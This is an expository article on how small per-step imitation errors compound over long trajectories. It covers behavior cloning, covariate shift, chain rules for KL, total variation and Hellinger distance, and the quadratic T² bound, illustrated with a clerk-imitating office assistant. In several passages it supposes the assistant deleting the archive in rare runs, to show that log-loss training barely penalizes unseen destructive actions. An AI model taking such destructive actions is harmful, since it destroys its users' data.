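# How Small Imitation Errors Add Up over Long Trajectories

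## Imitators, trajectories and measures of error

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it. At each moment, the system tries to make the choice that person would have made. Engineers have used the method to steer vehicles, move robot arms and generate text. The imitation is never perfect, and in a task with many steps, an early mistake changes the situations the system faces later. How much damage small errors do over a long run depends heavily on the assumptions. Some theorems give a loss that does not grow with the length of the run, while others give a loss that grows exponentially.

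Suppose a firm records every click and keystroke one of its clerks makes for several months. It uses the recordings to build an assistant that handles her mail, invoices and files, then leaves the assistant running alone for a week. At one action every six seconds, day and night, the assistant takes about 100,000 actions, and suppose that once in 10,000 actions it does something the clerk would not have done. The error rate alone does not determine whether the week's work will be nearly as good as hers or ruined.

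Meta has collected real recordings of this kind. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US staff's computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so it could build agents that do office work by themselves, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). By mid-September it had suspended the program, after workers protested and a leak exposed the collected data inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

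### From a policy to a distribution over runs

The clerk in this story is the *demonstrator*, the person or system whose choices the learner copies. The assistant is the *imitator*. A demonstrator can also be a machine. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), which studies agents built on language models, a "student" policy copies a "teacher" policy.

A run alternates between observations (a message arrives, a window opens) and actions (a click, a reply). The *history* at a given step is everything observed and done so far, including the newest observation. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on the history. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, T.

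A policy does not fix a trajectory by itself, because the customers, the mail server and the file system also have a part in what happens next. Together these make up the environment. Write p(a | h) for the probability that the demonstrator takes action a after history h, and e(o | h, a) for the probability that the environment then produces observation o. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of all the factors in order:

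P(trajectory) = e(o₁) · p(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂) · …

Replacing the demonstrator's policy p with the imitator's policy q, while keeping the environment the same, gives Q, the imitator's distribution over trajectories. Suppose the clerk answers a certain kind of letter herself with probability 0.9 and forwards it otherwise. Customers complain about an answer 20 percent of the time, and she always passes complaints to her manager. The two-action trajectory "answer, complaint, manager" then has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 under P. If the assistant answers with probability 0.8 and passes on complaints with probability 0.95, the same trajectory has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.152 under Q. The customers' 0.2 appears in both products and cancels in the ratio P/Q, so the ratio depends only on the two policies. This cancellation lets the KL chain rule split the divergence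 between whole trajectories into a sum over steps.

### Behavior cloning and its log loss

The simplest way to build an imitator is *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning on the recorded demonstrations, with the history as input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. When actions are discrete, the usual training objective is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses natural logarithms, which give a loss of 0.22 for an action with probability 0.8 and 4.61 for an action with probability 0.01. Training adjusts the imitator's parameters to minimize the sum of these losses over all steps of all n demonstrated trajectories. For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers often minimize the squared distance between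 the imitator's action and the demonstrator's instead.

Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log losses along one trajectory add up to the negative log of Q(trajectory), apart from the environment's factors, which training cannot change. Fitting the imitator choice by choice is therefore the same computation as fitting a distribution over whole trajectories by maximum likelihood. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) build their analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* on this equivalence.

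Language models begin as behavior clones too. In pre-training, a model learns from human text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, with the log loss as its training objective. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat the prompt plus the text so far as the history, the next token as the action, and the environment as a process that only appends that token to the text. The demonstrator is the mixture of writers who produced the training corpus. When the model later works as an agent, its environment also adds web pages and error messages to the history.

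Developers train the agents they deploy by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score for the result and shifts its policy toward actions that scored well. Developers want such an agent to do better than the people whose text it learned from, and training has already exposed it to some of the consequences of its own mistakes. Theorems about behavior cloning therefore apply to it directly only insofar as it still copies a demonstrator. One can still compute the distance between its policy and a reference policy, but a low log loss on demonstrations no longer guarantees that this distance is small.

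### Covariate shift

The best-known difficulty with behavior cloning is that demonstrations of good performance don't show how to recover from mistakes. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) anticipated this problem. It described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, using a coarse camera image and range-finder readings to choose a direction of travel. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a person's driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the middle of the road. The network drove a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau planned to train it next on real images while a person drove, but he warned that it would need examples of returning to the center after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

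In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau carried out the plan, training the network on about five minutes of human driving. The recordings had the problem he had foreseen. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so they show no car half off the road and no steering that would bring one back. Because the network imitates the driver imperfectly, the van drifts a little when the network steers. The camera image is then unlike those in the recordings, so the network's steering becomes less reliable and the van may drift further.

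*Covariate shift* is the difference between the situations an imitator sees in training and those its own actions lead to. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still lists it among the main obstacles to trustworthy deployment of cloned policies. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that text generation has the same feedback loop, because a model's earlier tokens, good or bad, become part of the input for its later ones.

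Covariate shift does harm only when the imitator chooses badly in unfamiliar situations, and how often that happens depends on the learner and the task. An imitator that knew what the driver would do at the edge of the road, for example, would steer back.

Pomerleau generated the missing situations in software. His program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, and corrected the recorded steering direction to match. This turned each image into fifteen, covering positions up to 1.75 meters off the driver's line, and the network went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The method depends on geometry, which the programmer can use to calculate the right steering for a displaced van. No such formula gives what the clerk would have done after overwriting the wrong spreadsheet, so somebody would have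 to ask her. DAgger is based on this idea and collects the demonstrator's corrections in situations the imitator has reached.

### Four measures of the distance between P and Q

How far the imitator's runs depart from the demonstrator's depends on the measure, and the literature commonly uses four. The letter decision illustrates all four. The clerk answers with probability 0.9 and forwards with probability 0.1, while the assistant answers with probability 0.8 and forwards with probability 0.2. The same definitions apply when the outcomes are whole trajectories.

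*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is 0.1. It measures how much more likely any outcome, including a disaster, could be with the assistant in charge than with the clerk.

*Forward KL*, or KL(P‖Q), is the expected log of the ratio P/Q along the demonstrator's trajectories. In the example it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), about 0.037. It measures how much worse the imitator predicts the demonstrator than a perfect copy would. Because the clerk's own choices vary, even a perfect copy would have an average log loss of 0.325 on this decision. The assistant's is 0.362, and the difference of 0.037 is the forward KL.

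*Reverse KL*, or KL(Q‖P), is the expected log of the ratio Q/P over the imitator's trajectories. Here it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. It measures how strange the assistant's own runs would look to a person who expected the clerk.

*Squared Hellinger distance* is the sum, over outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. Here it is (√0.9 − √0.8)² + (√0.1 − √0.2)², or about 0.020. Some authors halve this sum, but Foster and colleagues do not, so their version ranges from 0 to 2. Its reciprocal is a rough guide to how many samples an observer needs to tell the two distributions apart, in this case about 50 letters. The squared Hellinger distance always lies between the square of the total variation distance and twice the total variation distance.

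With mild differences like these the choice of measure matters little. It matters a great deal when one side does something that the other never does:

| Demonstrator: usual action / other action | Imitator: usual action / other action | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 50% / 50% | 51% / 49% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
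| 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.010 |
| 99% / 1% | 100% / 0% | 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Suppose the other action is deleting the archive. If the clerk never does this and the assistant does it one time in a hundred, the reverse KL is infinite but the forward KL is only 0.010. Behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL. The recordings contain no deletions, so the assistant's tendency to delete affects the log loss only by lowering the probability it gives to what the clerk did from 100 percent to 99 percent. If instead the clerk occasionally deletes the archive and the assistant gives that action zero probability, the log loss becomes infinite the first time a deletion appears in the recordings. Log-loss training therefore penalizes omitting an action the clerk takes much more severely than adding one the clerk never takes, which is a drawback if the added actions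 are the main concern.

### Error per step, any deviation, total cost

Discussions of compounding error often mix up three quantities. To define them, we assume for now that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The *error rate per step*, ε, is the chance that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's own runs. The *chance of any deviation* is the probability that at least one action in a run differs. The *total cost* is the expected value of a run by the demonstrator minus that of a run by the imitator.

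An error rate of one in 10,000 steps can produce very different results over a week-long run of 100,000 steps. If the errors are independent, a run contains ten on average, and the chance of a run without any is about 0.00005. But suppose the assistant gets every step wrong under one rare setting of the accounting software, which occurs in one run out of 10,000, and makes no errors otherwise. The error rate per step is the same, but 9,999 runs out of 10,000 are flawless. In general, the chance of at least one error in a run lies between ε and T times ε (or 1, if that is smaller), and the error rate alone does not determine where in that range it falls.

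The harm also depends on what each error does. If each wrong action wastes a minute of somebody's time, scattered and bunched errors both waste ten minutes per run on average. If a single wrong action spoils the whole week, scattered errors ruin almost every run, while bunched errors ruin almost none. Foster and colleagues show that the imitator's expected loss in payoff, relative to the demonstrator, is at most the probability of any deviation multiplied by R, the range of possible total payoffs. The loss can be far smaller, since many deviations are harmless, and it can even be negative, since their setup doesn't require the demonstrator to perform well.

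The errors in both weeks were also counted in situations the clerk encountered. Once the assistant's own actions lead it into different situations, it may make errors more often, and in the worst case the total cost then grows with the square of T. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when a policy runs by itself.

Counting disagreements can mislead when the demonstrator's choices vary. If the clerk picks one of two greetings at random, a perfect copy of her will disagree with her half the time, and over a week they will almost certainly disagree at least once, even though P and Q are identical. The sensible replacement for the chance of any deviation is the total variation distance between P and Q, which equals the smallest chance of a mismatch over all ways of pairing up the randomness of the two runs.

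The chance of disaster is a special case of total cost, where a run has cost one if it contains a disaster and zero otherwise. The imitator's chance of disaster can exceed the demonstrator's by at most the total variation distance. This limit may be useless for a long run. With independent errors at the rate above, the total variation distance over the week is almost 1, because nearly every run of the assistant contains some small oddity that the clerk's runs lack. The distance can be this large even if the assistant never deletes anything important.

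## How divergence at each step adds up over a trajectory

KL divergence is the easiest of the four measures to extend from single steps to whole runs. The KL between two distributions over runs equals the sum of the expected KLs at each step, even when the steps depend on one another. The rules for combining steps are looser for total variation and squared Hellinger distance, but both stay finite even when KL is infinite.

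### The KL chain rule

Take any trajectory and divide its probability under P by its probability under Q:

P / Q = [e(o₁) · p(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂) · …] / [e(o₁) · q(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · q(a₂ | h₂) · …]

The environment's factors cancel, as they did in the letter example, and taking logarithms leaves one term per action:

ln(P / Q) = Σₜ ln[p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ)]

The forward KL is the average of the left side over the demonstrator's trajectories. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are independent, so

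KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E_P[ln(p(aₜ | hₜ) / q(aₜ | hₜ))]

The term for step t depends only on the history hₜ and the action aₜ, and nothing later in the run affects it. Given the history, the demonstrator draws aₜ from p(· | hₜ), so averaging over aₜ gives the KL between the two policies at that history. Only the average over histories remains:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E over hₜ from P of [KL(p(· | hₜ) ‖ q(· | hₜ))]

This is the *KL chain rule*. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves it for a model that takes turns with an environment, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a single generated text. The proof assumes that the environment responds to both policies the same way. If customers write differently once they learn that a machine is answering, the e factors no longer cancel and the sum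 gains extra terms for the customers' behavior.

We can check this with the clerk's letters. The choice between answering and forwarding contributes 0.0367, the forward KL found earlier. The clerk faces a complaint in 18 percent of runs (0.9 × 0.2) and always passes it to her manager, while the assistant does so with probability 0.95. The KL at that point is ln(1/0.95), or 0.0513, so it contributes 0.18 × 0.0513 = 0.0092. The total is 0.0459, which matches the KL computed directly by listing every possible trajectory.

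### Whose histories the average runs over

The histories in this sum come from the demonstrator, so an engineer can estimate the forward KL using only recordings of the clerk at work, without having the assistant act. The recordings should preferably be ones the assistant did not train on.

The log loss on those recordings equals the forward KL plus the log loss of a perfect copy. The second term is the same for every imitator, so minimizing the expected log loss also minimizes the KL between whole sequences, which *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) calls the *joint KL*. For a human demonstrator, nobody knows exactly what the log loss of a perfect copy would be, so with discrete actions the log loss is only an upper limit on the KL. It still ranks two assistants correctly, because the difference between their log losses equals the difference between their forward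 KLs.

An average over her histories can also hide a large divergence after a rare history. Li and colleagues give an example in which the policies agree everywhere except after one history, where the KL is 1. If that history has probability 0.000001, the joint KL is also 0.000001. A bound on the joint KL, however small, therefore doesn't limit how far the policies differ in the worst situation.

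Exchanging P and Q in the proof gives the rule for reverse KL:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E over hₜ from Q of [KL(q(· | hₜ) ‖ p(· | hₜ))]

The reverse KL averages over the histories the imitator produces. Computing it requires running the assistant and finding out, for each situation it reaches, how likely the clerk would have been to do what it did. In the letter example the reverse KL is infinite, because the assistant sometimes fails to pass on complaints and the clerk always passes them on. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reported no earlier imitation method that minimized the reverse KL over trajectories, since the learner cannot evaluate the expert's log probabilities.

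The obstacle disappears when the demonstrator is a language model. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a text, and at each position a teacher model assigns a probability to every token the student might have written next. *OPRD* (2026) describes the standard training objective as the reverse KL over whole responses, which the chain rule splits into a reverse KL for each token.

The teacher's probabilities can still be poor guidance. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that after a poor opening by the student, the teacher gives low probability to every continuation, and a student that matches it unlearns decisive reasoning. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) likewise describes guidance that loses fidelity along the student's trajectories. It also writes out the usual training update, which scores each token only by its own log ratio, even though the token also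 changes every later history. The chain rule remains exact, but on histories far from anything the teacher would have written, a small reverse KL shows only that the student resembles the teacher, whose predictions are unreliable there.

Nobody can compute the KL between two language models, in either direction, by listing every possible text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the common shortcut of sampling texts from the first model and averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it is sometimes negative, which a true KL never is. They use the chain rule to reduce the noise. At each position in a sampled text, they compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, and they add up the results. They prove that this method never increases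 the variance, and it reduced the variance substantially in tests on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning toward positive film reviews.

### What counts as a step

An agent's action usually consists of many tokens, and the chain rule applies to both tokens and actions. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) states that, for any two blocks of choices, the KL for the pair equals the KL for the first block plus the expected KL for the second given the first. We can apply this rule repeatedly to group tokens into words, words into actions, or actions into working days without changing the total KL.

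The KL per step depends on what counts as a step, so the figure can't be interpreted without that definition. Suppose each of the assistant's 100,000 weekly actions takes 50 tokens, and the KL per token is 10⁻⁸. The KL per action is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the total for the week is 0.05 whether we sum over tokens or actions. But if an engineer reports "10⁻⁸ per step" without defining a step, the week's total could be 0.05 (if a step is a token) or 0.001 (if it is an action).

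### Adding up total variation

Total variation distance has no exact chain rule, but a sum over steps limits it from above. The proof uses the fact that total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a history h and next action a, the difference splits into two parts:

P(h)·p(a | h) − Q(h)·q(a | h) = P(h)·[p(a | h) − q(a | h)] + [P(h) − Q(h)]·q(a | h)

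Add up the absolute values over all histories and actions, and halve the result. The part with p − q becomes the expected distance between the two policies on the demonstrator's histories. In the part with P − Q, the probabilities q(a | h) sum to one, so what is left is the distance between the two distributions over histories. That distance is no larger than it was after the previous action, because the environment produces the new observation in the same way for both. Each step therefore adds at most its own expected distance. Starting from zero and continuing to step T gives

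TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ E over hₜ from P of [TV(p(· | hₜ), q(· | hₜ))]

Li and colleagues prove the bound this way. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the corresponding bound averaged over the situations the imitator reaches instead.

The assistant's errors on the clerk's histories are enough for the bound, even though covariate shift takes the assistant into situations the clerk never met. If the two work side by side with their randomness matched so that they act alike for as long as possible, they share a history until they first differ, and that history is one of the clerk's. After that, the run already counts as different, and nothing the assistant does next can add to the count. The bound covers covariate shift because it assigns the maximum loss to every run in which the two differ.

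When the demonstrator's choices are fixed and the imitator departs from them with the same independent probability ε at each step, the distance has an exact formula. The imitator completes T steps without a departure with probability (1 − ε)^T, so

TV(P, Q) = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If each step independently has a probability ε of 1 in 10,000 of departing from the expert, the probability of at least one departure is 0.095 after 1,000 steps, 0.63 after 10,000 and 0.99995 after 100,000. Adding the per-step probabilities over T steps gives Tε, which is 0.1, 1 and 10 for these lengths. This sum is a good approximation while Tε is small, but it is useless as an estimate of the probability once it exceeds 1, since no probability can.

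The total variation bound also holds when the forward KL is infinite. If the clerk takes an odd action once in a million steps and the assistant never does, this difference contributes at most T divided by a million to the total variation distance.

### From KL to total variation: sum first, convert afterwards

Log-loss training controls KL, while a limit on the probability of some event calls for total variation. Two inequalities connect them, and Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, proves both. *Pinsker's inequality* is

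TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

If there are only two outcomes, and one has probability x under P and y under Q, calculus shows that the KL is at least 2(x − y)². If there are more outcomes, we can pick any event and merge them into two groups, according to whether the event happened. Merging outcomes never increases KL, so the inequality holds for every event, including the one whose probability differs most between P and Q.

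Pinsker's inequality becomes empty when the KL exceeds 2, since it then allows a total variation above 1. The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* never does:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)))

Its proof uses the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum of √(P·Q) over all outcomes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that 1 − TV² is at least the square of the overlap, and Jensen's inequality shows that the square of the overlap is at least e^(−KL). For small KL, the bound is weaker than Pinsker's by a factor of about √2. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at a KL of about 1.594, below which Pinsker's bound is tighter.

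Both inequalities contain a square root, so the bound depends on whether one applies them before or after summing over steps. With a KL of 10⁻⁸ at each of a million steps, summing first gives a joint KL of 0.01, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to √0.005, or about 0.07. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step first gives a limit of √(10⁻⁸/2), or about 0.00007, per step. These limits add up to about 71, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. When the KL is the same at every step, applying the inequality before summing makes the bound √T times larger, which is 1,000 times here.

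| Steps (KL of 10⁻⁸ each) | Joint KL | Sum, then Pinsker | Sum, then Bretagnolle–Huber | Pinsker at each step, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 71 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7,100 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 2.2 | 0.99998 | 71,000 |

Summing KL over steps can give a much tighter bound than summing total variation distances. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time have a total variation distance of 0.01 for a single toss, so the sum over 100 tosses is 1. The KL per toss is about 0.0002, or 0.02 over 100 tosses, which limits the total variation distance to 0.1. The true distance over 100 tosses is about 0.08. The biased coin produces one extra head on average, while chance alone moves the count by about five either way, so it is hard to tell from a single run which coin produced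 it. Small changes in the probabilities of actions the demonstrator already takes add up slowly in the same way.

Errors add up faster when the imitator takes actions the demonstrator never takes. If the demonstrator's choice at a step is fixed and the imitator gives it probability q, the KL at that step is ln(1/q) and the total variation is 1 − q, which is never larger. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses this inequality to avoid the square root. If all the demonstrator's choices are fixed, the total variation over the run is at most the joint KL, so the bound in the million-step example is 0.01 instead of 0.07. Converting KL to total variation at each step doesn't loosen the bound, provided one uses the inequality above rather than Pinsker's.

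Li and colleagues encountered this problem in reinforcement learning for language models. Developers often generate text with one program and compute the training updates with another, and rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Suppose the KL is at most 0.0001 per token. If we convert each token's KL to total variation with Pinsker's inequality and then sum, the bound on the distance between the two distributions over the text so far reaches 29 by the last token of a 4,096-token answer. If we sum the KL first and then convert, the bound is 0.45. Li and colleagues add that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens, so they also track total variation directly.

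### An approximate chain rule for squared Hellinger distance

Much of the theory of log-loss imitation uses squared Hellinger distance, whose chain rule is only approximate:

(1/7)·H²(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ E over hₜ from P of [H²(p(· | hₜ), q(· | hₜ))] ≤ 4T·H²(P, Q)

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) proves the left half, which says that the distance between whole runs is at most seven times the sum over steps. The right half follows from a lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), which shows that the expected distance at any one step is at most four times the distance between whole runs. Summing over T steps gives the factor 4T. The constants are the same whether or not the distance is defined with a factor of one half.

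The factor of T on the right is necessary. In the earlier example, the assistant gets every step wrong under one rare setting of the accounting software, which occurs in one run out of 10,000. The squared Hellinger distance between whole runs is 0.0002, because only the rare runs differ. The expected squared distance at each of the 100,000 steps is also 0.0002, so the sum over steps is 20. The sum can therefore be T times the distance between whole runs, and anyone who trains on a per-step Hellinger loss may be reducing a poor measure of how many runs go wrong.

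### Why the sum is linear when cloning is famous for quadratic growth

If the terms stay the same size, the KL sum and the total variation bound both grow in proportion to T. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this, because the terms can change in size. If the assistant predicts the clerk less well late in the week, it adds more on Friday than on Monday. Even so, linear growth seems to conflict with the T² growth that behavior cloning is notorious for.

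The sum of error rates limits the chance that a run departs from the demonstrator's at all, while the quadratic bound limits the expected loss in payoff. Foster and colleagues cap that loss at the chance of departure times R, the range of total payoffs. Over T steps with error rate ε, the chance is at most Tε. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T, so the loss is at most T²ε. With an error rate of one in a million, a run of 1,000 steps has at most a 0.001 chance of any departure and an expected loss of at most one point. Doubling the length doubles the limit on the chance but quadruples the limit on the loss, because R doubles too. When a run can only pass or fail, R is 1, so the limit on the loss grows linearly with length.

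The order of summing and converting affects these bounds too. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* sums first and bounds the loss by T·√(KL(P‖Q)/2), which grows as T^1.5 if the KL per step is constant. Converting at each step would give T². Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, take the square root of the per-step KL in a setting where runs never end and later rewards count for less. Their bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, the number of steps whose rewards still carry appreciable weight.

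### When a large joint KL means little

KL has no upper bound, so it can keep growing long after two runs have clearly diverged. In the accounting example, if the assistant gives the clerk's action a probability of 1 percent at every step under the rare setting, each of those steps has a KL of 4.6. The joint KL is then 0.0001 × 100,000 × 4.6, or 46. At that value, both Pinsker's inequality and Bretagnolle–Huber allow a total variation of practically 1. The true total variation is at most 0.0001, because 9,999 runs out of 10,000 are identical in distribution.

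Differences in wording can also inflate the total. If the clerk opens 60 percent of her letters with "Dear" and the rest with "Hello", while the assistant uses each half the time, the KL is 0.02 per letter. Over 10,000 letters the total is about 200, and anyone who counted the greetings could tell which of them wrote the letters. But if customers respond to both greetings alike, and neither the clerk nor the assistant later acts differently because of them, the invoices paid and the files kept have the same distribution whoever writes the letters.

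As before, merging outcomes never increases KL. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) proves a version of this general principle for imitators that learn from results instead of actions. It shows that the KL over pairs of successive states is at most the KL over states and actions. The difference is the KL that remains in the choice of action once you know the states before and after it. For the clerk, this remaining KL comes from the different ways of typing a letter that leave the office in the same condition.

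A large total can also hide a difference that matters. If the assistant deletes the archive in one run out of a thousand and the clerk never does, that adds only about 0.001 to a joint KL of 200, too little to notice in the total. The difference shows up only when we group the trajectories by whether the archive survives and compare the assistant with the clerk on that outcome alone.

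## Worst-case theorems: quadratic and exponential growth of error

Behavior cloning's reputation for compounding error rests largely on one theorem. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a cloned policy performs worse than the expert by at most an amount that grows with the square of the run's length. Later theorems show that the growth can be exponential for continuous actions such as steering angles. These are worst-case results, and the worst case happens only in certain kinds of environments.

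### The T² bound

Suppose the demonstrator's choices are fixed, and each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. If the imitator has an error rate of ε per step on the demonstrator's own runs, then

imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

The previous section reached this limit by charging the full cost T to every run that contains a deviation. Counting step by step gives the same limit and also shows when a run can reach it. Let ε₁, ε₂, … be the error rates at each step, which add up to Tε. With their randomness matched as before, the chance that the clerk and the assistant have parted by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. Before they part, their costs are equal. Afterwards, the assistant's cost at any step exceeds the clerk's by at most 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

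Σₜ (ε₁ + … + εₜ)

Each of the T sums in parentheses is at most Tε, which gives T²ε.

The error rate at step t appears T − t + 1 times in this total, so earlier errors add more to it. If the error rate is the same at every step, the total is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. If all the errors fall on the first step, it is exactly T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes the cost in Ross and Bagnell's example as (1 − Tε)·J + T²ε, where J is the demonstrator's cost. This is the cost of an imitator that incurs the maximum, T, with probability Tε and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator.

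The theorem also covers demonstrators whose choices vary. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) replace the error rate with the average total variation distance between the two policies on the demonstrator's histories. They get the same bound, capped at T because the total loss in a run can't exceed T.

If the assistant in the office has an error rate of one in 10,000 and takes 100,000 actions, T²ε is a million. That is ten times the largest possible cost, so the theorem gives no useful bound. In the worst environment, where one mistake makes everything after it worthless, the assistant would make its first mistake after about 17 hours on average and waste about 90 percent of the week.

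Only the bound on accumulated cost grows quadratically with T. Imitation errors raise the probability of any single event, such as the loss of the archive, by at most Tε.

### Mistakes that feed on themselves

Kääriäinen gave an early example of quadratic growth in 2006, in a problem of predicting sequences. As Ross and colleagues report it, the predictor learns to produce the next output from the previous correct one, with error rate ε. When it runs alone, it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is then

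T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

A simple case reproduces this formula. Suppose the correct sequence is all zeros, and the predictor copies the bit it receives but flips it with probability ε. In training it always receives a zero, so it is wrong with probability ε. When it runs on its own output, one flip turns the zero into a one, which it then copies until another flip restores the zero. Its output at step t is wrong if the number of flips so far is odd, which has probability [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]/2. Adding these probabilities over T steps gives the formula.

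For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes. If errors did not feed back, there would be 0.1. The table compares this example with an environment where the first mistake spoils every later step:

| Steps (ε = 0.001) | Chance of any slip | Mistakes without feedback | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Steps lost if the first mistake spoils the rest | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
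| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 10 | 4,750 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes in Kääriäinen's example by 87, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies them by only 17, because by then about half of all outputs are wrong and that share cannot rise further. The loss grows quadratically in runs that are short compared with 1/ε. In longer runs, it approaches a fixed share of the steps.

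After a slip, the copying predictor is no more likely to slip than before, but it is now copying the wrong symbol. A demonstrator who took over could correct the sequence at the next step. Error can therefore grow quadratically even when mistakes are reversible, provided the imitator doesn't repair them.

Covariate shift can make imitation errors worse. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that steers a car in a video game from screenshots. A simple linear predictor was accurate enough on the human player's screenshots, and its held-out error was close to its training error, which rules out both a poor model and overfitting. The learner still drove the car off the road, even after training on a very large data set.

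Bagnell adds that T in the theorem can be how long one mistake keeps causing trouble, rather than the actual number of decisions. If the effects of any mistake, including further mistakes it provokes, die out within k steps, the extra cost is at most about kTε. When an assistant misfiles a letter and this doesn't affect how it handles the next one, k is about 1, however many letters it handles. But k is close to T if the assistant builds a week of accounts on a wrong opening balance.

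### The same square in runs without an end

The bound of Xu and colleagues for runs that never end contains the same square. The reward at step t has weight γ^t for some γ just below 1, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If the average KL per step on the demonstrator's states is at most ε, and no reward exceeds R_max in size, the imitator's loss is at most

2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

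The bound has no square root when the policies are deterministic. Suppose the demonstrator and imitator both belong to a finite set of deterministic policies, and behavior cloning trains on m recorded state-action pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in total reward is then at most 2R_max/(1 − γ)² times [ln(number of policies) + ln(1/δ)]/m. With a million candidate policies, a million recorded pairs, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.37 times R_max, compared with a maximum total reward of 100 times R_max.

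They show that the square is unavoidable in the worst case with an example of three states, a starting state and two that the system can never leave. The right first action leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the wrong one leads to no reward. The starting state has a weight of 1 − γ in the average over steps. With γ = 0.99, an imitator that picks the wrong first action 1 percent of the time has an average error rate of 0.0001, but it loses about one point of reward, which is 0.0001 × 100².

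### Can a better learner avoid the square?

Ross and Bagnell's example shows that an imitator with error rate ε can lose T²ε, but not that a sensible learner would produce such an imitator. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning matches the demonstrator perfectly in that example after a single demonstration. They therefore ask how much the best possible learner must lose when it has only n demonstrations.

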